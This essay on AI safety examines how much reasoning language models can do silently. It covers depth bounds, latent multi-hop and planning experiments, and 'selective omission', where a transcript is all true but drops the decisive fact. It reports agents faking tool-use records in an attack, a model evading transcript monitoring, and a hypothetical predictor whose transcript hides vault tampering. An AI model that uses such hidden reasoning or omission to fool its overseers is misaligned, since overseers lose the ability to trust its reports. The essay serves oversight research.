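Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps in one forward pass of Gemma 3 1B by working through its operations by hand. Of its 26 layers, 22 attend to a window of only 512 tokens and contribute 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and contribute 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Converting tokens into activations and back adds 48. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at the full context of 32,768 tokens. Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, has a total of 11,662 at its full context of 128,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps for the smaller model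 and 20 for the larger. The smaller model could chain together about 45 million steps over a transcript of 10,000 tokens, but no more than 4,490 without producing a readable token.

### Why a bound is not a measure of ability

These figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure one circuit that works, and a shallower one might exist. Their automatic counting software misses some shortcuts, which raises its count for Gemma 3 1B to 5,728. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure, in which each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values. Its count for the same model is 1,954.

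Even if we knew the exact depth, we could not tell from it what a model can work out. A step here is a single operation such as an addition, and most of a layer's steps go into summing long lists of numbers. A step of reasoning, such as getting from "the panel drops" to "the lens is blocked", could take several layers. The calculated bound also depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for a model with random weights as for a trained one.

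Larger models don't always have greater depth, either. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic counter on two Gemma 4 models and got 21,235 steps for the 26-billion-parameter model but only 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter one. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers twice runs a repetitive procedure for rescaling numbers, which adds 12,200 steps in total. The procedure takes in only 16 numbers at a time and uses no learned weights, so the model can't be doing any hidden reasoning there. Redwood Research calls the inclusion of these steps a flaw in its measure.

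A bound of this kind implies that a model can't silently complete a chain of inference that needs more steps than its depth allows. It is unclear how low the bound has to be to be reassuring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes two views. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, would say that an AI relies mainly on text as long as no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses words. By his way of counting, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so GPT-3 could repeat its pass 250 times between words and still meet this standard. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has been asking specialists in circuit complexity about such arguments, and reports that a bound on depth helps much only if it is very low.

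Irving's point seems stronger. Nobody has shown that deceiving an overseer takes more than 4,490 additions and multiplications in a row, or more than 100,000. Experiments on what models can do without writing out their reasoning test this more directly. Redwood Research also favours running them, but notes that researchers have no standard way to elicit a model's best performance and that the results come only after training. Developers can calculate depth before they build the model.

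### Facts that need only a lookup

The serial limit applies to long chains of steps that a model has to work through at the time, not to recall. GPT-2, for example, gets from "Beats Music" to "Apple" within one pass. If the SmartVault's predictor has learned from many plans in which a panel covers the lens, it may recognise another one, and it can then use that fact in its forecast without writing it down. The same goes for an inference of two or three short steps. The architecture does not guarantee that the fact or the inference will appear in the text.

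Training can also replace a long chain of steps with a lookup. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify City 50337 from distances in its prompt, but often named it straight away after fine-tuning on them. Other researchers have trained models to do in a single pass what had taken several written steps. Such training doesn't change the architecture, so it doesn't raise opaque serial depth. Redwood Research also excludes training from the count, because otherwise every model would have an enormous depth. That makes sense for comparing architectures, but it means a model can count as having low depth even if it stores the conclusion of a very long calculation in its weights and retrieves it in a few layers.

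Even a chain of inference that is too long for one pass doesn't have to appear in full in the transcript. Suppose the forecast takes forty steps and the model can manage four per pass. It has to pass some result through the text about ten times, but the architecture doesn't determine which results those are. The step about the panel may fall between two of them and never be written out. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that on a hard task, the transcript might contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

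They also leave open whether the worst actions require much reasoning, and they expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more in their activations. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lowered its estimate of how much hidden reasoning is needed after a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of those agents faked records of their use of software tools. An AI that can do this only needs to work out how to fake a record in one pass, rather than devise a whole escape plan, because the fake record could give it room to think unobserved.

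OpenAI's findings about its GPT-6 Astra model are similar. The model's system card reports that Astra could evade monitoring of its transcript under adversarial conditions, mostly when told to. Because OpenAI saw no sign of steganography, it suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. The serial limit offers no protection on those tasks.

### Designs that carry more than text

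The bound for an ordinary transformer holds because only a written token can take a late layer's result back to an early layer. Other designs provide other routes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived bounds for several of them, with K as the number of unwritten "thoughts" or revisions:

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent blocks in place of attention | O((L + T) log D) |
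| Continuous latent thoughts, if unreadable | O(L · K(log T + log D)) |
| Persistent memory, if unreadable | none in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, if every draft is readable | the depth of one pass |

Several of these entries depend on what counts as readable. Redwood Research proposes a rule that developers can apply before training. A node counts as readable if the model learned from human material to produce ordinary tokens there, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. The text counts even if people can't follow it, for example because reinforcement learning has garbled it, so a low depth by this rule doesn't guarantee a legible transcript.

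On this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. For the usual design, Redwood Research gives a rough formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 1,976, close to the detailed count. Redwood Research estimates that depth in such models doubles only every three to four years.

Recurrence can be an exception to this pattern. A recurrent block passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a calculation can continue for as long as the text does. This is why T appears in the table without a logarithm. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, are less worrying than they look because a shallower circuit can compute the same result in parallel, so Redwood Research classes the increase from these designs as only moderate.

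Looping is another kind of recurrence, in which a transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If it repeats the whole pass k times, its depth is k times as great, so 32 layers used twice are about as deep as 64 used once. In September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, describes the alarm that followed. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, though Kahn's account could give the impression that a looped model writes only its final answer. Looping adds hidden computation before the next token, just as additional ordinary layers would.

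Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that this would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops, currently set low. It is uncertain how far that number could usefully be raised. Huginn, a research model, can run 64 loops, but a literature survey written by a language model for *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* lists later models with four loops and two. That survey was mostly unchecked. Even doubling the depth matters, because ordinary scaling would take years to do it. Redwood Research notes that Astra's transcripts are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. It considers greater depth a possible contributor, but the cause is unclear.

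A limit on loops per token may not limit the depth of a whole transcript. Looped models need a large cache, since each loop produces activations that later tokens may need. A model can save memory by reusing cache slots. Suppose it runs ten loops per token but has only five slots for each token, so the sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop then reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop, so information passes from a later loop to an earlier one without going through the text. Each token can add five loops to the chain of computation, so after 1,000 tokens it can be 5,000 loops long, even if the tokens are filler. The paper on Huginn describes a scheme of this kind, but that doesn't mean Astra uses one. Pachocki didn't specify whether his comparison with GPT-4 was per token or for a whole transcript.

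Continuous latent thoughts are designed to bypass tokens. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the model's final activations back into its first layer in place of a token. A thousand such thoughts multiply the depth by a thousand, which would be about 4.5 million steps for a model like Gemma 3 1B. A milder variant feeds back a blend of the most likely tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count this blend as readable, because it consists of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Redwood Research would not, because such blends never appeared in the human text the model learned from. A thousand-step chain of blends therefore has the depth of one pass on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' view and of a thousand passes on Redwood's.

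Memory that lasts between conversations doesn't change the depth if the model keeps it as text. If the model stores activations instead, it can repeatedly read them back, process them further and store the result, so the depth grows for as long as the system runs. Agents that send each other activations can build up depth in the same way.

Text diffusion is the best-studied case. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, writes a whole block of text at once. It starts from random tokens and revises every position up to 48 times, passing the current draft and a list of numbers for each position from one revision to the next. If nobody can read these intermediate states, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model it is based on. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its depth in practice is about a third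 of that maximum. If people can read the intermediate states, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues rebuilt each list of numbers from only the tokens the model then considered likely at that position. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% didn't lower the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position. This is good evidence that most of what passes between revisions is guesses about the final text. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on how the model was built and trained. Redwood Research still classes the model as deep because it expects such readings to work less well as models grow.

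In one test, researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often put in the 3 first, used it to calculate the later terms, and changed it to "Gold" once those had settled. The 3 was therefore missing from the finished text, though it could be seen in the intermediate drafts.

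## What models have been shown to work out without writing

Experiments give an overseer a better idea of how many inferences fit in one pass than the step counts for Gemma 3 do, since those don't measure inferences. Researchers have traced a few unwritten inferences through a model's activations. They have also set tasks that a model can solve only by making a known number of inferences before it writes its first word.

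### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for that intermediate step in the model's activations.

Individual neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to build a replacement model that approximates the feed-forward layers with 30 million "features". Only a few are active on any one input, and many of them match something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, software calculates how strongly each active feature raises later features and the final answer. The researchers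 then group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also raise "Austin" directly, as if the model had memorised that the two go together.

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by altering activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. In the best test, the researchers took "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the "Texas" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must have been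 using the Texas step.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes. The Dallas trace is good evidence that a model can make a two-step inference in a single forward pass, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, the same model answers 95. The trace contains two parallel calculations that combine to give this answer. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5.

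When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the trace shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a different process. The explanation and the method can therefore differ without any intent to deceive. This explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a reasoning transcript, but a model could learn in the same way to write textbook steps before an answer.

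The features for adding a 6 and a 9 are also active when no one has asked for a sum. One example is a list of scientific references in which the model was about to write the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. Neither the founding date nor the addition appears in the text. When the researchers substituted the features for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

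### Joining two facts

Most tests of silent inference check a model's answers rather than trace its activations. The model is given a two-hop question, which requires joining two facts, and must answer without writing anything first. One example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The first fact connects the song to John Lennon, and the second connects Lennon to Yoko Ono.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the model made both hops. Pages about the song often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could associate the two without using Lennon, or it could guess. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer the United States because her name often appears near it,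 or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, take those results to mean that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' apparent success at two-hop questions. They add that the question remains unsettled because searching an entire training corpus for such overlaps is too difficult.

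Whether a model derived a conclusion or memorised it matters to an overseer in new situations, even though the transcript omits the conclusion either way. No training document combines the facts about one particular owner's vault, so a model that could only recall ready-made conclusions would have to combine those facts in writing or miss the conclusion.

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 693 sets of facts, each about a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with 30 wordings of every question. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the question that joins the two facts, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to join them. For the other 243, the models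 saw only the separate facts in training and had to join them in the test.

The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and combined them well when they could write out the steps. When they could not, they did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen assigned the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

The order in which the layers hold the facts doesn't seem to explain the failures. If the birthplace is in layer 10 and the marriage in layer 20, the model identifies Russ's spouse too late to look up where she was born. But facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, which should give an accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and the models still failed. Rewarding Llama for representing the spouse in layer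 10 didn't help either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines the assumption that successive hops line up with successive layers.

The models did succeed when the two invented facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also join an invented fact to a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It is unclear why this works when joining the facts about Russ and Hay does not. Python appears in a vast number of ordinary training documents, while Hay appeared in only two facts, so perhaps a model must learn the linking term well before it can use it to connect two facts. Other researchers have trained models until the models joined facts reliably, but *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, notes that most of this evidence comes from toy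 models and artificial tasks.

Tests that use invented facts may therefore underestimate how well models infer silently, while memorised answers inflate their scores. A third approach uses real facts that nobody is likely to have combined. Ryan Greenblatt did this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

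| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the joined ones when it could reason in writing.

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts in which Greenblatt wrote the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. He considers the higher scores more relevant to safety, because a model at work usually has plenty of other tokens it can use for hidden computation. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt began the model's answer for it and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back. He estimates a bit less than a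 10% chance that unreported reasoning substantially inflated the result.

When the prompt supplied the facts in tables and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops and answered more than 75% of the four-hop questions correctly. This task is much simpler because the model only has to match entries, without recalling anything. It is also common when an AI system works from a manual or a set of files.

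Models have improved on these tests faster than at least one forecast implied. In January 2023, AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps. He proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, and set 2026 as the deadline. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

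### Searching a graph in silence

Two-hop questions depend on what a model knows, so it is hard to increase their difficulty one step at a time. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle with adjustable depth, and the prompt contains everything the model needs to solve it.

The puzzle is a star graph, in which several branches of equal length run outwards from a central node and each node has a random number. The model gets a shuffled list of connected pairs, the number at the centre, and a target at the end of one branch. It must name the first node on the branch that leads to the target. Suppose the centre is 4, the target is 5, and the pairs are 9–22, 4–31, 17–9, 8–5, 4–17 and 31–8. Working backwards, 5 connects to 8, 8 connects to 31, and 31 connects to the centre, so the answer is 31. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model can't tell which one to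 take without following the connections.

The depth m is the number of links between the centre and the target, which is three in this example. Guessing among k branches gives an accuracy of 1/k, so Xu and colleagues rescale the scores:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The researchers credited a model with a given depth if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin, however small, for at least one number of branches.

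Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, with only the right answer to learn from. This makes the training signal all-or-nothing. A model that learns to trace two links back from the target, when it needs to trace four, still has to guess the branch. Its score doesn't improve, so training doesn't reinforce what it has learned. The training records fit this account. Models quickly learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which scores no better than guessing the branch. After that, they either jumped abruptly to near-perfect scores or, in the case of the smallest model, memorised the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones.

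| Model | Greatest depth | Training on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 3 | from scratch |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | fine-tuned |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | 4 | fine-tuned |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | 5 | fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | none, examples in the prompt |

GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the smallest model. Larger models did far better with more branches, but only slightly better with longer ones. The number of layers didn't seem to be the obstacle either, since the small transformer failed at a depth of four with 8, 16 and 32 layers. Going from 8 to 32 layers quadrupled its opaque serial depth without improving what it learned.

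Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt. In the other models, such examples never worked better than fine-tuning, so seven is probably an underestimate of the depth GPT-5.4 could learn to handle. Its performance declined gradually, from nearly perfect at a depth of four to an average of about 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six.

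Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out each step back from the target. These models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest in the study, after only 20 weight updates.

### Finding a strategy and executing it

No model learned to solve graphs of depth six, seven or eight by training on them, but models trained on graphs of depth five could solve some of depth eight. They must have been able to carry out a deeper search than they could learn from answers alone. A deeper graph only requires repeating the same search more times.

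Models can work through only a limited number of steps without writing. When Qwen 2.5 7B failed on graphs deeper than the ones it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. In those cases, it had worked back from the target but hadn't reached the first node.

Models can learn to search much deeper without writing when their training includes easy examples. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Saparov and others, who trained small transformers on shallow and deep problems together. This lets a model learn a one-link search first and then lengthen it, and these models searched at least 15 steps deep in a single pass with almost no mistakes. Xu and colleagues also taught their own small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the written steps from its training. On graphs with two branches, it reached a depth of six without writing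 any steps, twice the depth it had reached without this help. The method worked less well on more complicated graphs.

Xu and colleagues conclude that current models fundamentally need written reasoning for complex tasks with many steps, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They removed easy examples from training, but ordinary training data is full of easy and hard versions of the same problem. They acknowledge that real tasks may also offer partial clues that a star graph lacks. GPT-5.4 is better evidence for their view, since it presumably learned from such mixed data and still got no further than seven steps. The ceiling seems real for the models they tested, on this puzzle, under ordinary training. It isn't a limit of the transformer design, and a developer might raise it unintentionally, for instance by training a model on progressively shorter transcripts.

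### How far ahead a model plans

Writing a sentence can also require planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In another test, they activated features for an arbitrary word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for the upcoming rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined.

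*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) says a model plans silently if its activations represent a later word or idea, and this representation causes the model both to write it and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to predict a later word from the activations isn't enough, because the numbers after "0, 2, 4, 6" are predictable even though continuing the sequence takes no planning.

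The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an", which requires planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to select the noun before it writes "an". Among Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, while amplifying them in cases where a model had failed made it much more likely. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often settled on a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it, which Claude had done.

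Planning a whole argument is harder for models. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to read a model's activations at each point in a transcript and predict what came later. They tested 12 kinds of task on Qwen3-32B and on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks. When the task was to say whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list, predictions of the final answer were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, until the transcript had counted the last digit. Accuracy then rose above 90%. The activations also gave little indication of how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where the length of the input was enough to predict it.

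On questions of general knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the researchers could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the transcript. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately. The researchers describe them as a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a finished chain of reasoning.

This short horizon isn't necessarily a limit on ability. A model that is about to count the digits in writing doesn't need to count them beforehand, and a network used to look for a plan in the activations may miss one that is there. Still, these studies give no evidence that models commonly work out a long argument in full before writing it down.

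The newest model in these papers is GPT-5.4, which only *The Depth Ceiling* tested. None covers GPT-6 Astra or the Claude and Gemini models released since. Scores on two-hop questions rose sixfold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the figures are better treated as a lower bound on what current models can do.

### The camera behind relay 7

The SmartVault can illustrate what these ranges mean for tampering, though no experiment has tested this case. Suppose an action in a plan opens relay 7, and relay 7 powers the camera. The predictor has to combine these two facts to infer that the plan will cut off the camera, which is a two-hop inference. If the display repeats its last good frame whenever the camera loses power, the predictor needs a third hop to infer that the owner will see a picture of the diamond.

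Both inferences are within the measured range. If the prompt contains the vault's wiring list, the task resembles Greenblatt's tables, on which Opus 4.5 made no mistakes at two or three hops. If the predictor has to recall the facts from separate training documents, Gemini's 60% and 34% are a better guide, and Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that the predictor might fail altogether if relay 7 had appeared only once or twice in training. Longer wiring resembles a star graph, in which GPT-5.4 could sometimes trace seven links with the help of examples, so placing a few junction boxes between the relay and the camera wouldn't reliably force the predictor to write out its reasoning.

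In most of the experiments, the question specified which facts the model should combine. Nobody asks the predictor about relay 7, but its forecast will be wrong unless it takes the relay into account, so the task still requires the inference, much as completing the *Polymer* reference required a sum.

Designing the tampering is much harder. To steal the diamond unnoticed, a model would have to compare many possible sequences of actions, anticipate what the owner will check, and make each step fit the ones before. None of these studies shows a model doing that without writing, and the results on star graphs and planning give some reason to doubt that the tested models could. The SmartVault's predictor doesn't have to do this, because a separate search proposes the plans and the predictor only needs to recognise what a given plan will do to the camera. An agent that plans its own actions could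 also avoid this work if the opportunity is already in its input, for example in a manual that lists which relay powers the camera.

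## Omitting the decisive fact when every written step is true

Suppose the vault has different wiring. Opening relay 7 now leaves the camera running but disconnects it from the owner's monitor and connects a recorder instead, which plays footage from the night before. One plan does this as its third action, and while the recording plays, the thief carries the diamond out. The predictor correctly forecasts that the monitor will show the diamond on its pedestal. Before giving the forecast, it writes this transcript:

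> Action 3 opens relay 7. The image will then be steady. It will show the diamond.

### Checking the transcript

All three sentences are true, and even a checker who knew everything about the vault would have to mark them as true. The third action opens relay 7. The image is steady because the recording doesn't flicker, and it shows the diamond because the diamond was there last night.

The owner still concludes that the diamond is in the room, because she adds her own assumption that the monitor shows what is there. That assumption is nearly always true, so she is unlikely to notice making it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a predicted observation with the predicted reality to show where the human simulator goes wrong, and this transcript covers only the observation. If the predictor had added "Relay 7 switches the monitor to a recording", the owner would still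 have accepted the other three sentences, but she would have dropped her assumption.

A careful reader might ask why opening a relay should steady the picture, but there are innocent explanations. The relay might stop a motor that shakes the camera, for example, and ordinary reasoning often skips steps this large.

The predictor's transcript is a case of selective omission, which means leaving out the decisive fact while every statement made is true. Four conditions have to hold:

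1. Every statement in the transcript is true.
2. The model uses the missing fact to reach its output.
3. The reader can't work the fact out from the transcript and what she already knows.
4. Learning the fact would change her answer to the question she is reading the transcript to settle.

"Selective" describes the text, which contains some of the relevant truths but not the one that matters most. It doesn't imply a motive.

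The last two conditions separate selective omission from harmless brevity. The predictor also left out the relay's voltage and which wall it is on, but neither would change the owner's mind. Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the reader. An engineer who knows the wiring would understand "opens relay 7", and a technician who only wants to stop the monitor flickering doesn't need the missing fact.

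### Lies, mistakes and codes

According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. The predictor's three sentences don't meet this definition, because they match what the predictor has computed. On the traditional view, nobody can lie by failing to make a statement, so "lies of omission" are not lies. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also distinguishes between lying, deception and withholding information.

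Others use the word more widely. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) uses "lying by omission" for deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This materiality requirement is close to the fourth condition above. The definition also requires the withholding to be deliberate, but under the same document, models should also give a legible account of the possible side effects of their actions, especially those the request didn't clearly imply. A model that followed this in its reports to the owner would tell her about the recording whether or not omitting it would have been deliberate.

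The transcript more closely resembles what philosophers call a palter, a true statement made to mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. "The image will then be steady" could reassure the owner in the same way, although calling it a palter would assume that the predictor meant to mislead her.

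Some philosophers also distinguish deceiving people from keeping them in the dark, which leaves them ignorant but doesn't involve a false belief, such as thinking that the capital of Estonia is Riga. The owner does have a false belief, that the diamond is in the room. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 analysis the encyclopedia discusses, would count letting someone acquire or keep a false belief as deception by omission. For example, you might let a colleague believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons when you know the company forced him out.

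A transcript can also lack a fact because the model got it wrong. If the predictor thought relay 7 controlled a fan, it might write much the same three sentences until the last, where it would probably forecast an empty pedestal because it would expect the live camera to show the theft. Its mistake would show up in the forecast, whereas in selective omission the forecast is right because the model has used the missing fact.

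The transcript is not steganography either, since the three sentences contain no hidden code. Another copy of the predictor might still infer that the image comes from a recording, but only because its own weights store what relay 7 does.

### What the reader is entitled to expect

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers normally give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. If the purpose is to decide whether to run the plan, the predictor's transcript contains too little information.

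People use this maxim to interpret what others leave out. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes, as the teacher expects, that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the teacher must know his work and would have praised it if he could. The owner has no clue that anything is missing, so she takes the three sentences to be all she needs.

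It isn't clear that the owner is entitled to rely on Grice's maxim, because the predictor writes its transcript on the way to a forecast and may not be writing for her at all. She may be in a similar position to the FBI agents in another of the encyclopedia's examples, who listen in on a telephone call between two other people. People who write notes for themselves leave out what they already know, and by that standard the transcript may contain exactly as much as the predictor needs. The owner can rely on the maxim only if training has led the predictor to write for a reader who doesn't know the wiring.

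### Truthful and honest AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose standards for what AI systems may assert. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty:

truthful: for every statement S, if the AI states S, then S is true

honest: for every statement S, if the AI states S, then the AI believes S

Both definitions apply only to what the AI states, so neither requires it to state anything. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements would satisfy both. The transcript about relay 7 also satisfies both.

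They choose truthfulness as their main standard, partly because outsiders can compare a statement with the world without determining what the AI believes. An honesty standard also has a loophole, because a system rewarded for false statements can come to believe them and still count as honest. Selective omission is an easier way to comply, since the system can keep its accurate beliefs and leave out the awkward one.

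Evans and colleagues deliberately keep their standard narrow, and it should almost never oblige an AI to reveal any particular fact. They would also like AI to be "broadly truthful", which includes being informative and not using true statements to mislead, but they consider this too vague to enforce. The narrow standard is sensible for rules about AI speech in general, but it isn't enough for an overseer who relies on the transcript to find out about tampering.

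She needs something closer to the converse, that if the AI believes S, it states S. Evans and colleagues want this as well, but only when someone asks a suitable question. Without some limit it would be impossible, because a transcript has no room for everything in the weights. A workable version would cover only decisive facts:

for every S, if the AI believes S and S is decisive for the reader, then the AI states S

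Checking this means finding out what the AI believes. The advantage of truthfulness as a standard was that nobody had to do that.

### Whether omission needs intent

The four conditions for selective omission don't include intent. Many philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey hold that deception has to be intentional, and use "mislead" for the wider class of cases, but Chisholm and Feehan allow for unintentional deception. The owner of the stolen diamond ends up with the same false belief under either definition.

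Some researchers' classifications of AI behaviour also cover cases without intent. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. They leave intention out of the definition because it is unclear whether current systems have beliefs or intentions in the ordinary sense. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists two forms of omission: behavioural, which includes missing context and unstated uncertainty, and strategic, which is withholding information to protect a goal. The transcript about relay 7 could be an example of either form with the same wording.

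Seeing what the predictor writes in other situations would help to distinguish concealment from a general habit of omission. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar test for lies, in which the facts are changed to see whether the statement follows the truth or the speaker's interest. Here, relay 7 could connect a backup battery instead of a recorder. If the predictor mentions what relays do when this is harmless but omits it when it would cause alarm, something has selected for concealment, with or without an intention. If it never mentions what relays do, leaving out the recording is part of a general habit.

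The difference affects what the owner should try next. A predictor that generally doesn't explain relays would probably explain relay 7 if she asked, but one whose training had selected for concealment might keep concealing in its answer.

### How training could teach it

The simplest way for training to produce selective omission is to reward the forecast and ignore the transcript. If the predictor forecasts the image equally well with and without the sentence about the recording, both transcripts earn the same reward, so training gives it no reason to include the sentence. Whether the sentence appears then depends on habits the predictor picked up elsewhere, such as from how people explain things in its training text.

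A developer may also want shorter transcripts, since every token costs money. The reward might then be:

reward = accuracy of the forecast − c × number of tokens

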